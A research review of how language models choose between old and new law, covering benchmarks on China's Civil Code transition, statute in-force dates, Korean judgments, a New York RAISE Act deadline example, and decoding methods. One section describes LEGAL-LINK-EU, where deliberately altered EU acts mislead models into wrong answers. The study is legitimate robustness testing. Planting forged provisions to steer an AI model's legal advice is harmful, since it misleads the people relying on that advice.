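Courts keep applying the old law for years after a major reform, because many of the disputes that reach them arose before the change. Their judgments show which version of the law a judge applied to facts whose dates are known, so researchers can test models on real cases without writing the answers themselves.

China's Civil Code has led to many judgments decided under repealed law. It took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Marriage Law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, first released in August 2026, Huang and colleagues used this change to build TALD-Bench (short for temporal applicable-law determination). It contains 51,956 civil judgments issued from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Code and half under the statutes it replaced.

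### How the benchmark scores an answer

The model receives the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, and must list the applicable articles with the full name of each law. The prompt contains no statutory text, so a model that cites the wrong version of a law has selected the wrong version from memory rather than overridden supplied text.

The court's own citations are the reference answer. To match old law with new, the benchmark treats each part of the Code as the new version of the statute it absorbed, so that Book III, on contracts, is the new version of the Contract Law. The score for a case is then:

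score = statutes for which the model names the right version / statutes cited by the court, the model or both

Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan from 2017 and its guarantee, and the court cites the Contract Law and the Security Law. A model that cites the Contract Law and the Code's rules on security has one of two statutes right and scores 0.5. A model that cites only the Code scores 0. A model that cites both old statutes plus the old Marriage Law scores 0.67, although it never chose the wrong version. The score therefore depends on citing the right provisions as well as the right version, and even a model that always chose the right version would rarely reach 1.

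### The lean towards the Civil Code

Huang and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each run used 100 random cases from each half of the benchmark, and the scores below are averages over four runs. The last column gives the share of errors in which the court applied an old statute and the model cited the Code.

| Model | Old-law cases | New-law cases | Errors citing the Code for old facts |
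|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 | 69% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 | 0.730 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 | 79% |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 | 0.800 | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.092 | 0.746 | 85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 | 0.787 | 89% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 | 0.798 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 | 0.765 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 | 89% |

Every model scored at most 0.24 when the old law governed and at least 0.70 when the Code did. The standard errors are at most 0.03, so chance can't explain the gap.

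The error shares are harder to interpret because they pool both halves of the benchmark. They are also weighted so that a case with three statutes counts no more than a case with one. Most of the errors came from the old-law half, where the opposite mistake is impossible by definition, so a high share is partly automatic. The share of errors that involved only unrelated law is more informative, and it was just 6% to 20%. Even if all of those errors fell in the old-law half, the models would still have cited the Code in at least 79% of their weighted errors there.

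Newer models do better but still have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues later tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families at several levels of reasoning effort, and every configuration scored lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best old-law score, 0.410 at medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323, far above Opus 4.6. More reasoning effort did not reliably improve results, and Sol's score fell to 0.329 at maximum effort.

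Medium reasoning effort raised Sol's old-law score by 0.29 compared with no reasoning, but lowered its new-law score by 0.11. If Sol had only cited old statutes more often regardless of the dates, it should have lost about as much as it gained, so it apparently also made better use of the dates.

### What the models knew

Huang and colleagues argue that the models have learned the old law but fail to use it. They support this with two short tests. In the first, a model must identify which of two statutes a provision comes from, such as the old Succession Law or the Code's book on succession. The nine models got between 88% and 100% of 50 such questions right, where guessing would give 50%. The second test has 16 questions on the rules for moving from the old law to the Code. One question is which law governs a dispute about performance in 2021 or later under a contract made before 2021. The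 correct answer is the Code. In the results published in August, the models scored between 81% and 100% on this test.

In a harder test in the August version, Huang and colleagues took the old-law cases that eight of the models had got wrong and asked each model to recite the old articles it should have cited. The recitations scored from 0.83 for GPT-5.4 to nearly 1 for Gemini on a measure of shared characters, where 1 is a perfect match. But the Code kept much of the old wording, so a model that recited the new version by mistake could also score well.

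Choosing between two named statutes is easier than recalling the right one unprompted. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models for the full title of the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at about 61%, and GPT-5.4 reached 60%. On average, in 85% of the errors, models named the right statute but got the version label wrong. Some of these errors may be slips in labelling more than gaps in knowledge, since GPT-5.4 often left out the label.

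Models evidently have patchy knowledge of version histories, but TALD-Bench requires less of it. For a contract dispute from 2017, a model only has to write "Contract Law" instead of "Civil Code" and does not need to know the year of any amendment.

The model also has to supply article numbers, and it may cite the Code if it recalls the Code's articles more easily than the old Contract Law's. Neither of the multiple-choice tests would reveal this. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law in 13 amended versions dating from 2000 to 2025. Every model did better on versions from 2021 and 2022 than on earlier or later ones.

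### Reminding the model to check the dates

The best evidence that the models had usable knowledge of the old law comes from tests in which Huang and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt. The short version told the models to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The long version also stated the rule of non-retroactivity and its main exceptions. Neither named the statute that applied. The table shows scores on old-law cases with no reminder, the short one and the long one.

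| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.092 / 0.394 / 0.436 | 0.013 / 0.028 / 0.080 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 / 0.416 / 0.457 | 0.021 / 0.087 / 0.167 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.080 / 0.337 / 0.435 | 0.013 / 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.148 / 0.330 / 0.323 | 0.035 / 0.035 / 0.041 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.028 / 0.386 / 0.512 | 0.080 / 0.078 / 0.066 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.020 / 0.350 / 0.395 | 0.292 / 0.264 / 0.164 |
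| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 / 0.474 / 0.486 | – |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.093 / 0.280 / 0.298 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 / 0.113 / 0.156 | – |

With reasoning on, the short reminder brought eight of the nine models to between 0.28 and 0.47. A model that had never learned the old statutes could not have improved this much, because the reminder gave it no law to cite. With reasoning off, the short reminder barely helped, and Qwen3-30B got worse.

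Claude Opus 4.6 also gained little. It answered 94% of the questions on the transition rules correctly, but scored only 0.156 even with the long reminder, which restated the most important of those rules. This fits the view that the problem is in applying knowledge, and it shows that telling a model the rule may not be enough.

Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so the gains may not come entirely from models reading the dates. A warning about retroactivity could lead a model to cite old statutes more often regardless of the dates, which would raise its score on these cases even if it became worse on new-law cases. The long reminder makes this more likely because it instructs the model to check whether the facts require the old law. Testing the same reminders on the new-law half would show how much of the gain came from reading the dates.

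### Reasoning ability and reasoning training

General reasoning ability hardly predicted success on old-law cases. Huang and colleagues compared the ranking of up to 13 model configurations on these cases with their rankings on three well-known tests of science, academic problem-solving and programming. Without a reminder, the rank correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. With so few configurations, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero.

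With a reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. The rise seems to come mostly from whether reasoning was switched on, not from more capable models making better use of the reminder. Among the seven configurations with reasoning on, the correlation between the science test and the score with the long reminder is about −0.2.

In the August version of the paper, Huang and colleagues went further and said that stronger reasoners tend to do worse. They suggested that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, narrows the lines of thought a model considers until it goes straight to the newest law. In support, they measured how uncertain four open models were about the next word when reasoning about versions of the law. The reminders raised both this uncertainty and the scores.

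That is weak support, because a reminder to consider two versions would probably make any model less certain when it mentions them. Huang and colleagues did not vary the training, and they acknowledge that their evidence is not causal. The scores without a reminder also fit the theory poorly. Of the six models tested in both modes, four did better on old-law cases with reasoning on, and the two smaller Qwen3 models did worse.

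### Other reasons for the low scores

Some of the errors may come from the wording of the question. It begins "If you encounter the following legal case" and gives no date for the decision, so a model could take the case to be a current one. The dates in the facts should correct that impression for a careful lawyer. But a reminder about timing could improve a model's answers either by clearing up this misunderstanding or by prompting it to use information it already has, so the improvement fits both explanations.

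The reference answers are also less certain than they look when reduced to a score. *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2022) gives the Supreme People's Court's transition rules in Chinese and German. Facts from before 2021 normally fall under the old law, but facts that continue past the start of 2021 normally fall under the Code. The Code also governs an older contract that was void under the old law but would be valid under the Code. Where the old law offers only a general principle, a court must apply that principle but may draw on the Code's more specific provisions in its reasoning.

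One case can therefore involve both versions. Suppose a supplier and a shop signed a contract in 2019, and the shop failed to pay for deliveries in 2020 and again in 2022. Under Article 20 of the rules, the old law governs the dispute over the 2020 deliveries and the Code governs the 2022 dispute. A lawyer might properly cite both the Contract Law and Book III of the Code, but the benchmark allows only one version of each statute and marks an answer that cites both as wrong. Two legal experts checked about 1% of the judgments to see whether the program had extracted the citations correctly, but that check would not reveal whether a court had chosen the wrong version.

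Doubtful answers of this kind can't explain scores close to zero. With the reminders, several models scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on old-law cases judged the same way, so it must have been possible to match a large share of the reference answers. Mixed cases might help explain why, even with the reminders, models still scored well below their results on new-law cases.

The equal split between old and new law is another possible concern, because it affects how often the models seem to fail overall. It doesn't lower the old-law scores, since each half has its own average. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.42 across the two halves, but it would average 0.78 if only 5% of a law firm's cases fell under old law. Citing current law by default is sensible when most questions concern current law, but it is wrong when the facts date from before that law applied.

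The judgments are also not a fair sample of Chinese litigation. The South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop in judgments* reports that courts uploaded 19.2 million judgments in 2020 but only 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023. China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts* shows a widening gap after 2021 between the cases courts decided and the judgments they published. The missing judgments make it risky to generalise from the exact scores, though there is no obvious reason why they would have made the models look better.

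On balance, Huang and colleagues' interpretation holds up for most of the reasoning models they tested, which could find the old statutes once the prompt drew attention to dates. It is less secure for the same models with reasoning turned off, because the reminders had little effect on them and the knowledge tests were run on the reasoning versions.

### Why some models prefer old law and others new

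Models working from memory usually gave the old rule on the German questions about changes after the training cutoff, but usually gave the new one on TALD-Bench. The two results are compatible if a model tends to answer with the latest version that its training data covered well. For an amendment made after the cutoff, that is the old version. The Civil Code had been in force for years before developers trained most of these models, so their training data contained both the old statutes and plenty of writing about the new ones.

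As this account predicts, the recitation scores that Fan and colleagues report peak at 2021–2022, which they place near the models' training cutoff, and decline on either side. These scores measure how well a model remembers each version, but not which version it would choose for a case. In the German questions on older facts, Prior and colleagues found only mixed evidence of a preference for newer law.

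The same model could therefore wrongly apply old law for one user and new law for another. It might tell a German tenant that an email objection from February 2025 is invalid, because it learned only the old section 574b. It might also tell a Chinese trader that the Civil Code governs a contract dispute from 2017. Instructing the model to favour either older or newer law would make one of these mistakes more likely.

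TALD-Bench covers a single, unusually famous reform. Models may favor the Code because it is prominent, not because it is newer than the statutes it replaced. It gathers most of Chinese civil law in a single text under one name, and writers have cited it constantly since 2021. Testing the same models on minor amendments, where most published commentary still discusses the old wording, would help separate the effect of prominence from that of date.

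## Supplied provisions that are repealed, not yet in force or altered

In the copying tests and the tests with invented amendments, a model succeeds by following the statute in its prompt. A lawyer would first ask whether that statute applies. Users sometimes paste in a section that the legislature has repealed, one that has not taken effect, or a copy that somebody has altered. A model that follows such text correctly can still give bad advice.

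### A December incident under New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amending bill in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the amended act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

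This duty begins on 1 January 2027. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), ends with the note "NB Effective January 1, 2027". The Senate's page for the whole article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has the same note.

Suppose that at noon on 1 December 2026 a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. On 7 December a company lawyer pastes section 1422 into a prompt and asks whether the company has missed the deadline. The 72 hours from the determination would have ended at noon on 4 December, but the section was not in force on any of these dates, so the company missed no deadline under it.

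Dates closer to the new year are harder. If an incident happens in December but the developer only determines on 4 January 2027 that it occurred, the wording seems to require a report by 7 January, because the 72 hours run from the determination. A lawyer could reply that the section does not cover incidents from before it took effect. If the developer makes the determination on 30 December, the 72 hours would begin before the section is in force and end afterwards. Section 1422 has no transitional provision for either case, so a good answer would say that the law is unclear.

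### Reading the text and deciding whether it applies

The lawyer asks what section 1422 requires and whether it applied on 1 December. A model can answer either question correctly and get the other wrong.

| Answer to the lawyer | What the text requires | Whether it applied |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline was noon on 4 December, and the company missed it | Right | Wrong |
| The section set no deadline in December, but from 1 January it will allow 72 hours | Right | Right |
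| The section set no deadline in December, but from 1 January it will allow 15 days | Wrong | Right |

The first answer would pass a test of fidelity alone, and the third would pass a test of only the legal outcome. Marking the two separately avoids both mistakes. The second answer would be even better with a warning that other laws may require a report, because the RAISE Act's duties are in addition to any others. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amendments bring the Act into line with a similar one in California.

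In the official text, only an asterisk at the top and the note at the bottom show that the section is not yet in force. A user who copies just the paragraph with the 72-hour rule loses both. If the user copies everything except the last line, the only date left is 1 January 2028, from which the state office must produce annual reports. A model could wrongly give that date as the start of the whole section.

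Without a start date, a good answer explains what the section requires and says that the conclusion depends on whether the section was in force on 1 December. If the model has a start date from its training data, it can give that date as something to check, but it should not treat the missing date as a sign that the section is in force. The warning matters here because the subject is obviously recent and the user is asking about a particular date. Repeating it on every question would be tiresome, and it is pointless if the user only wants to know how many hours the section allows.

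Looking up the date can also introduce an error. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert on the act by the law firm Kilpatrick, wrongly gives the start date as 1 July 2027. Relying on that date would not change the answer for December, but it would wrongly excuse a developer who failed to report an incident in March.

An old copy of the act causes a worse error, because the start date it gives may have since changed. The New York State Senate also publishes the Assembly's version of the amending bill, which repeals the act's original article, inserts a new one, and changes the start date from the ninetieth day after the act became law to 1 January 2027. The act was signed in December 2025, so the ninetieth day fell in March 2026. A model given the original text and the date of signing could therefore correctly calculate from them that the act was in force by December 2026.

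### Recalling what was in force

If the prompt has no start date and the model can't search, it must rely on memory. LexKairos, the Chinese benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests this with three kinds of question about statutes, without supplying their text. The model must give the date a version took effect (485 questions), name the version in force on a given date (452), or decide whether a given version was in force on a given date (480).

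One of the yes-or-no questions is whether China's Arbitration Law was in force on 25 July 1995. The legislature passed it in August 1994, but it took effect only on 1 September 1995, so the answer is no. The question about section 1422 is of the same kind.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the eight models, first without and then with their reasoning mode.

| Model | Date a version took effect | Version in force on a date | Whether a version was in force |
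|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 / 81 | 60 / 59 | 67 / 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 / 86 | 60 / 61 | 64 / 93 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84 / 85 | 46 / 58 | 61 / 91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 / 59 | 40 / 37 | 49 / 79 |
| LegalOne-8B | 44 / 74 | 25 / 47 | 55 / 87 |

Reasoning helped most with the yes-or-no questions. A model that reasons can recall when the version took effect before comparing the two dates, while a model that answers at once has to do both in a single step. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 very slightly worse at naming the version and Gemini very slightly better. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, it left out the version label less often but more often invented one.

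With reasoning, all five models did better at deciding whether a version was in force than at giving its start date. This is probably because a rough idea of the date is enough for most yes-or-no questions. A model that dates the start of a law six months too late will still be right about any day several years later. The RAISE question allows much less error, since the incident falls one month before the start date. Li and colleagues do not report how scores varied with the distance between the date in the question and the start date.

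Arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle. In another part of LexKairos, GPT-5.4 picked the right number of days between two events in a case 98% of the time. It scored only 59% without reasoning and 69% with reasoning when it had to decide whether a right had expired under a statutory time limit, which also requires knowing the limit and identifying the event from which it runs.

### Korean cases on either side of a change

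LexKairos leaves open whether models would do better if the prompt described the change in the law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes such a description in each of its 100 questions on timing, along with a summary of a Korean judgment. The model must choose, from four combinations of when the act took place and when the trial was held, the one that would lead to the same conclusion as the judgment.

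In an invented example of the format, a legislature publishes a new criminal offence in March that takes effect in July. In the summary, a court acquits someone because the conduct was not yet an offence. The correct option could be an act in May and a trial in September. A model would reject that option if it considered only the trial date or treated the offence as law from publication.

The table separates judgments decided under the law before the change from those decided under the law after it. Guessing would score 25%.

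| Model | Law before the change | Law after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Llama scored far below chance on the older law, so they must have been biased towards the wrong options. Reasoning models showed the same bias towards newer law on TALD-Bench, although in this test the prompt described the change. More reasoning reduced the bias considerably, but GPT-5 hardly improved beyond low reasoning effort.

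The result provides little evidence about amended statutes in particular, because only 8 of the 100 questions concern an amendment. Of the rest, 48 concern a change in precedent and 44 concern a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional.

### Noticing that something is missing

A second part of CALRK-Bench tests whether a model can identify when the supplied provisions are insufficient to answer a legal question. Jung and colleagues built 279 questions from 22 real legal consultations. Each question supplies all the provisions needed for the answer, only some of them, or only related provisions that do not settle it. The model must select the further provision needed, or the option stating that none is.

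| Model | All provisions supplied | Some supplied | Only related provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 89% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97% | 65% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 64% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 33% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 88% | 65% | 72% |

Qwen3-30B without reasoning had the best score when some provisions were missing, but it also requested another provision in most cases where none was missing. A test with only incomplete prompts would have made the model seem able to tell when a provision was missing. A test on missing start dates therefore also needs some questions that supply the date.

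Jung and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models overconfident when they have only some of the provisions, because they fill the gap from memory. The results for GPT-5 and Qwen fit this explanation, but Gemini improved by about a point. Jung and colleagues also put unrelated Chinese legal questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the model rely less on memory. GPT-5's accuracy with some provisions missing rose by up to 4.4% at low effort, while random characters had almost no effect. These differences are weak evidence because they are small and the questions came from only 22 consultations.

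Noticing a missing start date is probably harder than this task. In CALRK-Bench, the model can see from the options that something may be missing and what it might be, but it gets no such hint when the lawyer pastes in section 1422 without its last line.

### How little is known about provisions not yet in force

No published study seems to have given models an enacted provision that is not yet in force and asked them to apply it to earlier events. LexKairos includes questions about the period between a law's passage and its effective date, such as the one on the Arbitration Law, but Li and colleagues do not score them separately. The amendment questions in CALRK-Bench also divide the timeline at the publication and effective dates, but there are only eight of them and they have no separate result, so they give no usable error rate.

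A test would not be hard to build. The German act that changed section 574b, for example, also contains published provisions that take effect only in 2027, 2028 or 2030. With section 1422, an experimenter could ask about a determination on 1 December 2026 and another on 1 February 2027, each with and without the note on the start date. With the note, the answer should change between December and February. Without it, the model should give a conditional answer, or give a start date from memory and say that it needs checking. A model that reports a missed deadline in all four prompts is following the wording regardless of whether it applies.

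### Altered European Union acts

There is more evidence on altered texts. Molfetta and colleagues built LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts from 1953 to 2025. The pairs come from EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, which records how one act affects another. The set has 161 questions on each of seven relations, such as one act repealing another, repealing it only by implication, correcting it or extending its validity.

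Each model answered the questions three times: without documents, with the true acts, and with altered versions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and the alterations. Its instructions for the alterations were to mislead the reader towards a wrong option without stating that option outright, for instance by moving a start date or widening a rule's scope. The prompt for both sets of documents included an instruction to use the texts where they were relevant and reliable, and to watch for misleading details.

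One question concerns the rules that governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but left those for herring in place. The altered version adds the word "uniform" to the title and a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and it moves the provisions on herring elsewhere. These changes make the new regulation appear to cover both fish, which is one of the wrong answer options.

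The table shows the percentage of answers that were right under the true acts.

| Model | No documents | True acts | Altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

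With the true acts, the stronger models could work out the effect of a repeal. GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered 88.8% of the questions on express repeal and 92.5% of those on implied repeal. With altered acts, both figures fell below 10%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was evidently drawing the intended conclusion from the altered acts. Altering only part of the text caused much of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B scored only 35.7% when 20% of the context was altered.

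Llama 3.1 8B did best on altered acts, and the smallest models were not the worst. But Llama also made the most mistakes with the true acts, so some of its apparent resistance may just be poor reading.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine. Their results clearly support this only for the two GPT-OSS models, which scored over 50% on medical questions with altered documents. Gemini scored 18.8% on those questions, slightly above its 14.0% in law, and the other four models did worse in medicine than in law.

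### What the indices measure

Molfetta and colleagues compare models using three indices calculated from these scores, each of which simplifies to a ratio of two error rates. GPT-OSS 120B's error rate is 37.4% without documents, 7.5% with the true acts and 86.6% with the altered ones.

- The *Grounding Inefficiency Index* is the error rate with true acts divided by the error rate without documents: 7.5 / 37.4 = 20%. Lower means that true documents helped more.
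- The *Parametric Override Index* is the error rate without documents divided by the error rate with altered acts: 37.4 / 86.6 = 43%. Lower means that altered documents did more harm to what the model could answer from memory.
- The *Citation Sycophancy Index* is the error rate with true acts divided by the error rate with altered acts: 7.5 / 86.6 = 9%. Lower is supposed to mean that the model defers more to altered documents.

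The third index is the product of the first two (0.20 × 0.43 ≈ 0.09), so it adds no information. It also penalises a model for reading true acts well. Llama appears far more resistant than GPT-OSS 120B on this index mostly because of its mistakes with true acts. Its value is 47% (32.0 / 68.2), but it would be 11% (7.5 / 68.2) if Llama had read the true acts as well as GPT-OSS 120B did and its score on altered acts had stayed the same.

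Molfetta and colleagues use these indices to argue that larger models resist misleading text less. The plain scores on altered acts are better evidence. Excluding Llama, these scores range from 17.7% to 20.3% for the three smaller models and from 13.4% to 14.0% for the three larger ones. The difference is consistent but small, and the models also come from different families.

### The same behaviour marked right and wrong

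LEGAL-LINK-EU counts following an altered text as a failure, whereas tests such as LeKUBE and BLT count it as a success. One of the altered EU acts gives a threshold of 2,900 million ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) instead of the original 2,800 million, and the model loses the mark if it applies the higher figure. An amendment test could use the same edit and fail the model for applying the lower figure.

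A model can't tell a genuine amendment made after its training cutoff from a skilful forgery by comparing the text with its memory, because both look like proper legislation and contradict what it has learned. A model that rejected every surprising provision would do well on altered acts but fail on real reforms, such as the change to section 574b.

On these figures, trusting the supplied text is usually the better policy. Compared with having no documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored 29.9 points higher with the true acts and 49.2 points lower with the altered ones. If it had to follow every document or ignore them all, following them would give more right answers as long as fewer than about 38% of them were altered like this (29.9 / (29.9 + 49.2) = 0.38). Few users are likely to face a rate close to that. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and someone who plants a false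 provision may choose a case where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

Molfetta and colleagues still have a point, because they asked for caution in their prompt and lawyers are expected to check their authorities. Some alterations, such as merely moving the provisions on herring, may also have left clues. But where the altered text was consistent and the model had not learned the true act, it could not have detected the change.

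The prompt could provide those means, most simply by stating the purpose. A user who asks a model to apply the wording as given, regardless of current law, wants fidelity, while a user who asks whether a company broke the law also wants the text checked. An instruction of this kind worked well for some models on simple facts in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. The milder warning in LEGAL-LINK-EU clearly did not have that effect on the models it tested.

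A copy with an official source, a revision date, a start date and the name of the amending act gives the model a reason to accept wording that contradicts its memory. Including the amending instruction shows what changed, but it also puts the old wording in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to keep its old answer. A forger can invent all of these details, so a model that can search should compare the text with the official version when the outcome depends on it.

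None of these studies tested whether such details change how a model treats the same altered provision. An experimenter could supply the EU act with the higher threshold and a note that the legislature had adopted the new figure before the date of the facts. In a second prompt, the note would instead describe the text as an unofficial copy that differs from the official one. A model that takes the note into account should apply 2,900 million in the first case and flag the figure as doubtful in the second. If it gives the same answer to both, it is either applying whatever text it is given or relying on the figure from its training.

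## Prompts and decoding rules that favour the supplied text

Without retraining a model, a user can change the wording of the prompt and, if the model is open, the rule for picking each next word. Unlike preference training, these changes do not alter the weights, so the old law remains in the model and the remedy has to work again on every question.

### Wording the prompt

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared several wordings on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. They swapped names in passages, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. The plainest prompt was the passage followed by the question. One variant added "based on the given text" to the question, and another opened with an instruction to use the passage. A third attributed the passage to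 a man called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", which the model could find only in the passage.

Zhou and colleagues also tried putting up to 16 solved examples before the question, using original passages in some runs and passages with altered facts in others. The table shows the memorisation ratio in each case.

| Prompt | No examples | Original examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
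| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The original examples made the model rely more on memory, presumably because their passages matched what it had learned in training and so did not show that the text should take priority. A law firm that puts sample questions in its prompts should therefore include some in which the supplied section differs from the version the model learned.

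Recent models leave less room for an instruction to help. Most of those in Jeripity Venkata's test adopted nearly all the false claims without one, and only Llama 4 Maverick had much room to improve. An instruction may help less when the model has to draw a conclusion from the text, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

GPT-5.5 also adopted fewer of the claims when it had already given its own answer in the conversation (84.0%) than when Jeripity Venkata mentioned that answer in a new prompt (98.2%). A tenant who has been given the old rule can probably avoid most of this drop by pasting the current section into a new conversation. With DeepSeek V3 and Llama, it would be wiser not to mention the earlier answer at all, because mentioning it lowered their adoption rates to 80.2% and 70.0%.

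### Telling the model that the law has changed

No published study seems to have measured the effect of adding a notice such as "this section was amended with effect from 1 January 2025" to an amended provision. The closest is a study by Ahmed and colleagues, reported in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tested outdated documents rather than outdated memory. Old documents led models to abandon correct answers, and stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. The reminder to check dates also helped most reasoning models in the study by Huang and colleagues, although those models were given no statutory text.

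A notice of amendment that repeats the old wording could make a model more likely to rely on it, because Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept a remembered answer more often when it also appeared in the prompt. Giving only the date of the change avoids this. An experimenter could compare prompts that have a notice quoting the old wording, a notice omitting it, and no notice. The test should also attach a false notice to some unamended sections, to check that the model doesn't invent a change.

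### Context-aware decoding

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a decoding rule uses these scores to choose one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model both with and without the document at each step and combines the scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

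α sets the strength of the correction, and the rule has no effect when α is 0. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries. The formula is the weighted sum that Mohsin and colleagues describe, with λ = −α, so support from the model's memory lowers an answer's score instead of raising it.

The invented amendment changes the deadline in section 574b from two months to three. The model has the amended section in its prompt and is about to write the number. The scores below are also invented.

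| Next word | With the section | Without it | Adjusted, α = 0.5 | Adjusted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" (old deadline) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| "three" (new deadline) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.75 | 7.0 |

Ordinary decoding picks "two", because 5.0 is higher than 4.5. But the section lowered the score of "two" by 1 and raised the score of "three" by 2.5, and the formula amplifies both changes. With α at 0.5, "three" scores 1.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 5.75 and "two" scores 1.5 × 5.0 − 0.5 × 6.0 = 4.5, so "three" is chosen, as it is at any α above about 0.14. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "three" would be 38% under ordinary decoding, 78% with α at 0.5 and 95% with α at 1.

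The method can only amplify the document's effect on the model's scores. Suppose the changed word in a long section barely affects them, so that "two" scores 6.0 and "three" 2.1 with the section in the prompt. With α at 1, "two" still leads by 3.8.

If the amended section is nearly identical to the old one, the correction could strengthen the model's preference for the old wording. If the question alone does not trigger recall of the old rule, the old word "two" and the new word "three" might both score 3.0 without the section. The familiar sentence in the prompt might then trigger the memorised ending and raise "two" to 5.0 but "three" only to 4.5. With α at 1, the correction would increase the lead of "two" from 0.5 to 1.0. Putting the old section in the second run, instead of no section, might solve this because the two runs would then differ only in the amended words. That variant seems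 to be untested, and it requires a copy of the old version.

Shi and colleagues found large gains on questions with swapped names. LLaMA 30B, which had no instruction training, went from 9.6% to 37.7% correct, while FLAN-T5 11B, which had been instruction-trained, rose from 73.0% to 77.1%. In another of their tests, which is closer to the case of an amended sentence, the model had to finish a well-known proverb with a prescribed new word, for example "Better late than" with "early". LLaMA improved from 25.8% to 50.6% and FLAN-T5 from 82.0% to 88.7%. Models that already follow instructions well evidently have less to gain.

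### Changing the correction from word to word

A fixed α corrects every word equally, although only a few words in an answer depend on the conflict. In "the tenant must object three months before the lease ends", the number matters far more than "the". Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, therefore calculate a new α for each token from three signals:

- how much the probabilities for the next token differ with and without the document (weight 0.5)
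- how much the model's internal states differ between the two runs (weight 0.3)
- how much the prediction changes between the middle and the last layer when the document is present (weight 0.2)

They multiply the weighted sum by 1.5 and never let α fall below 0.1. In one test, α averaged 0.84 on the words of the answer and 0.25 on function words such as "the".

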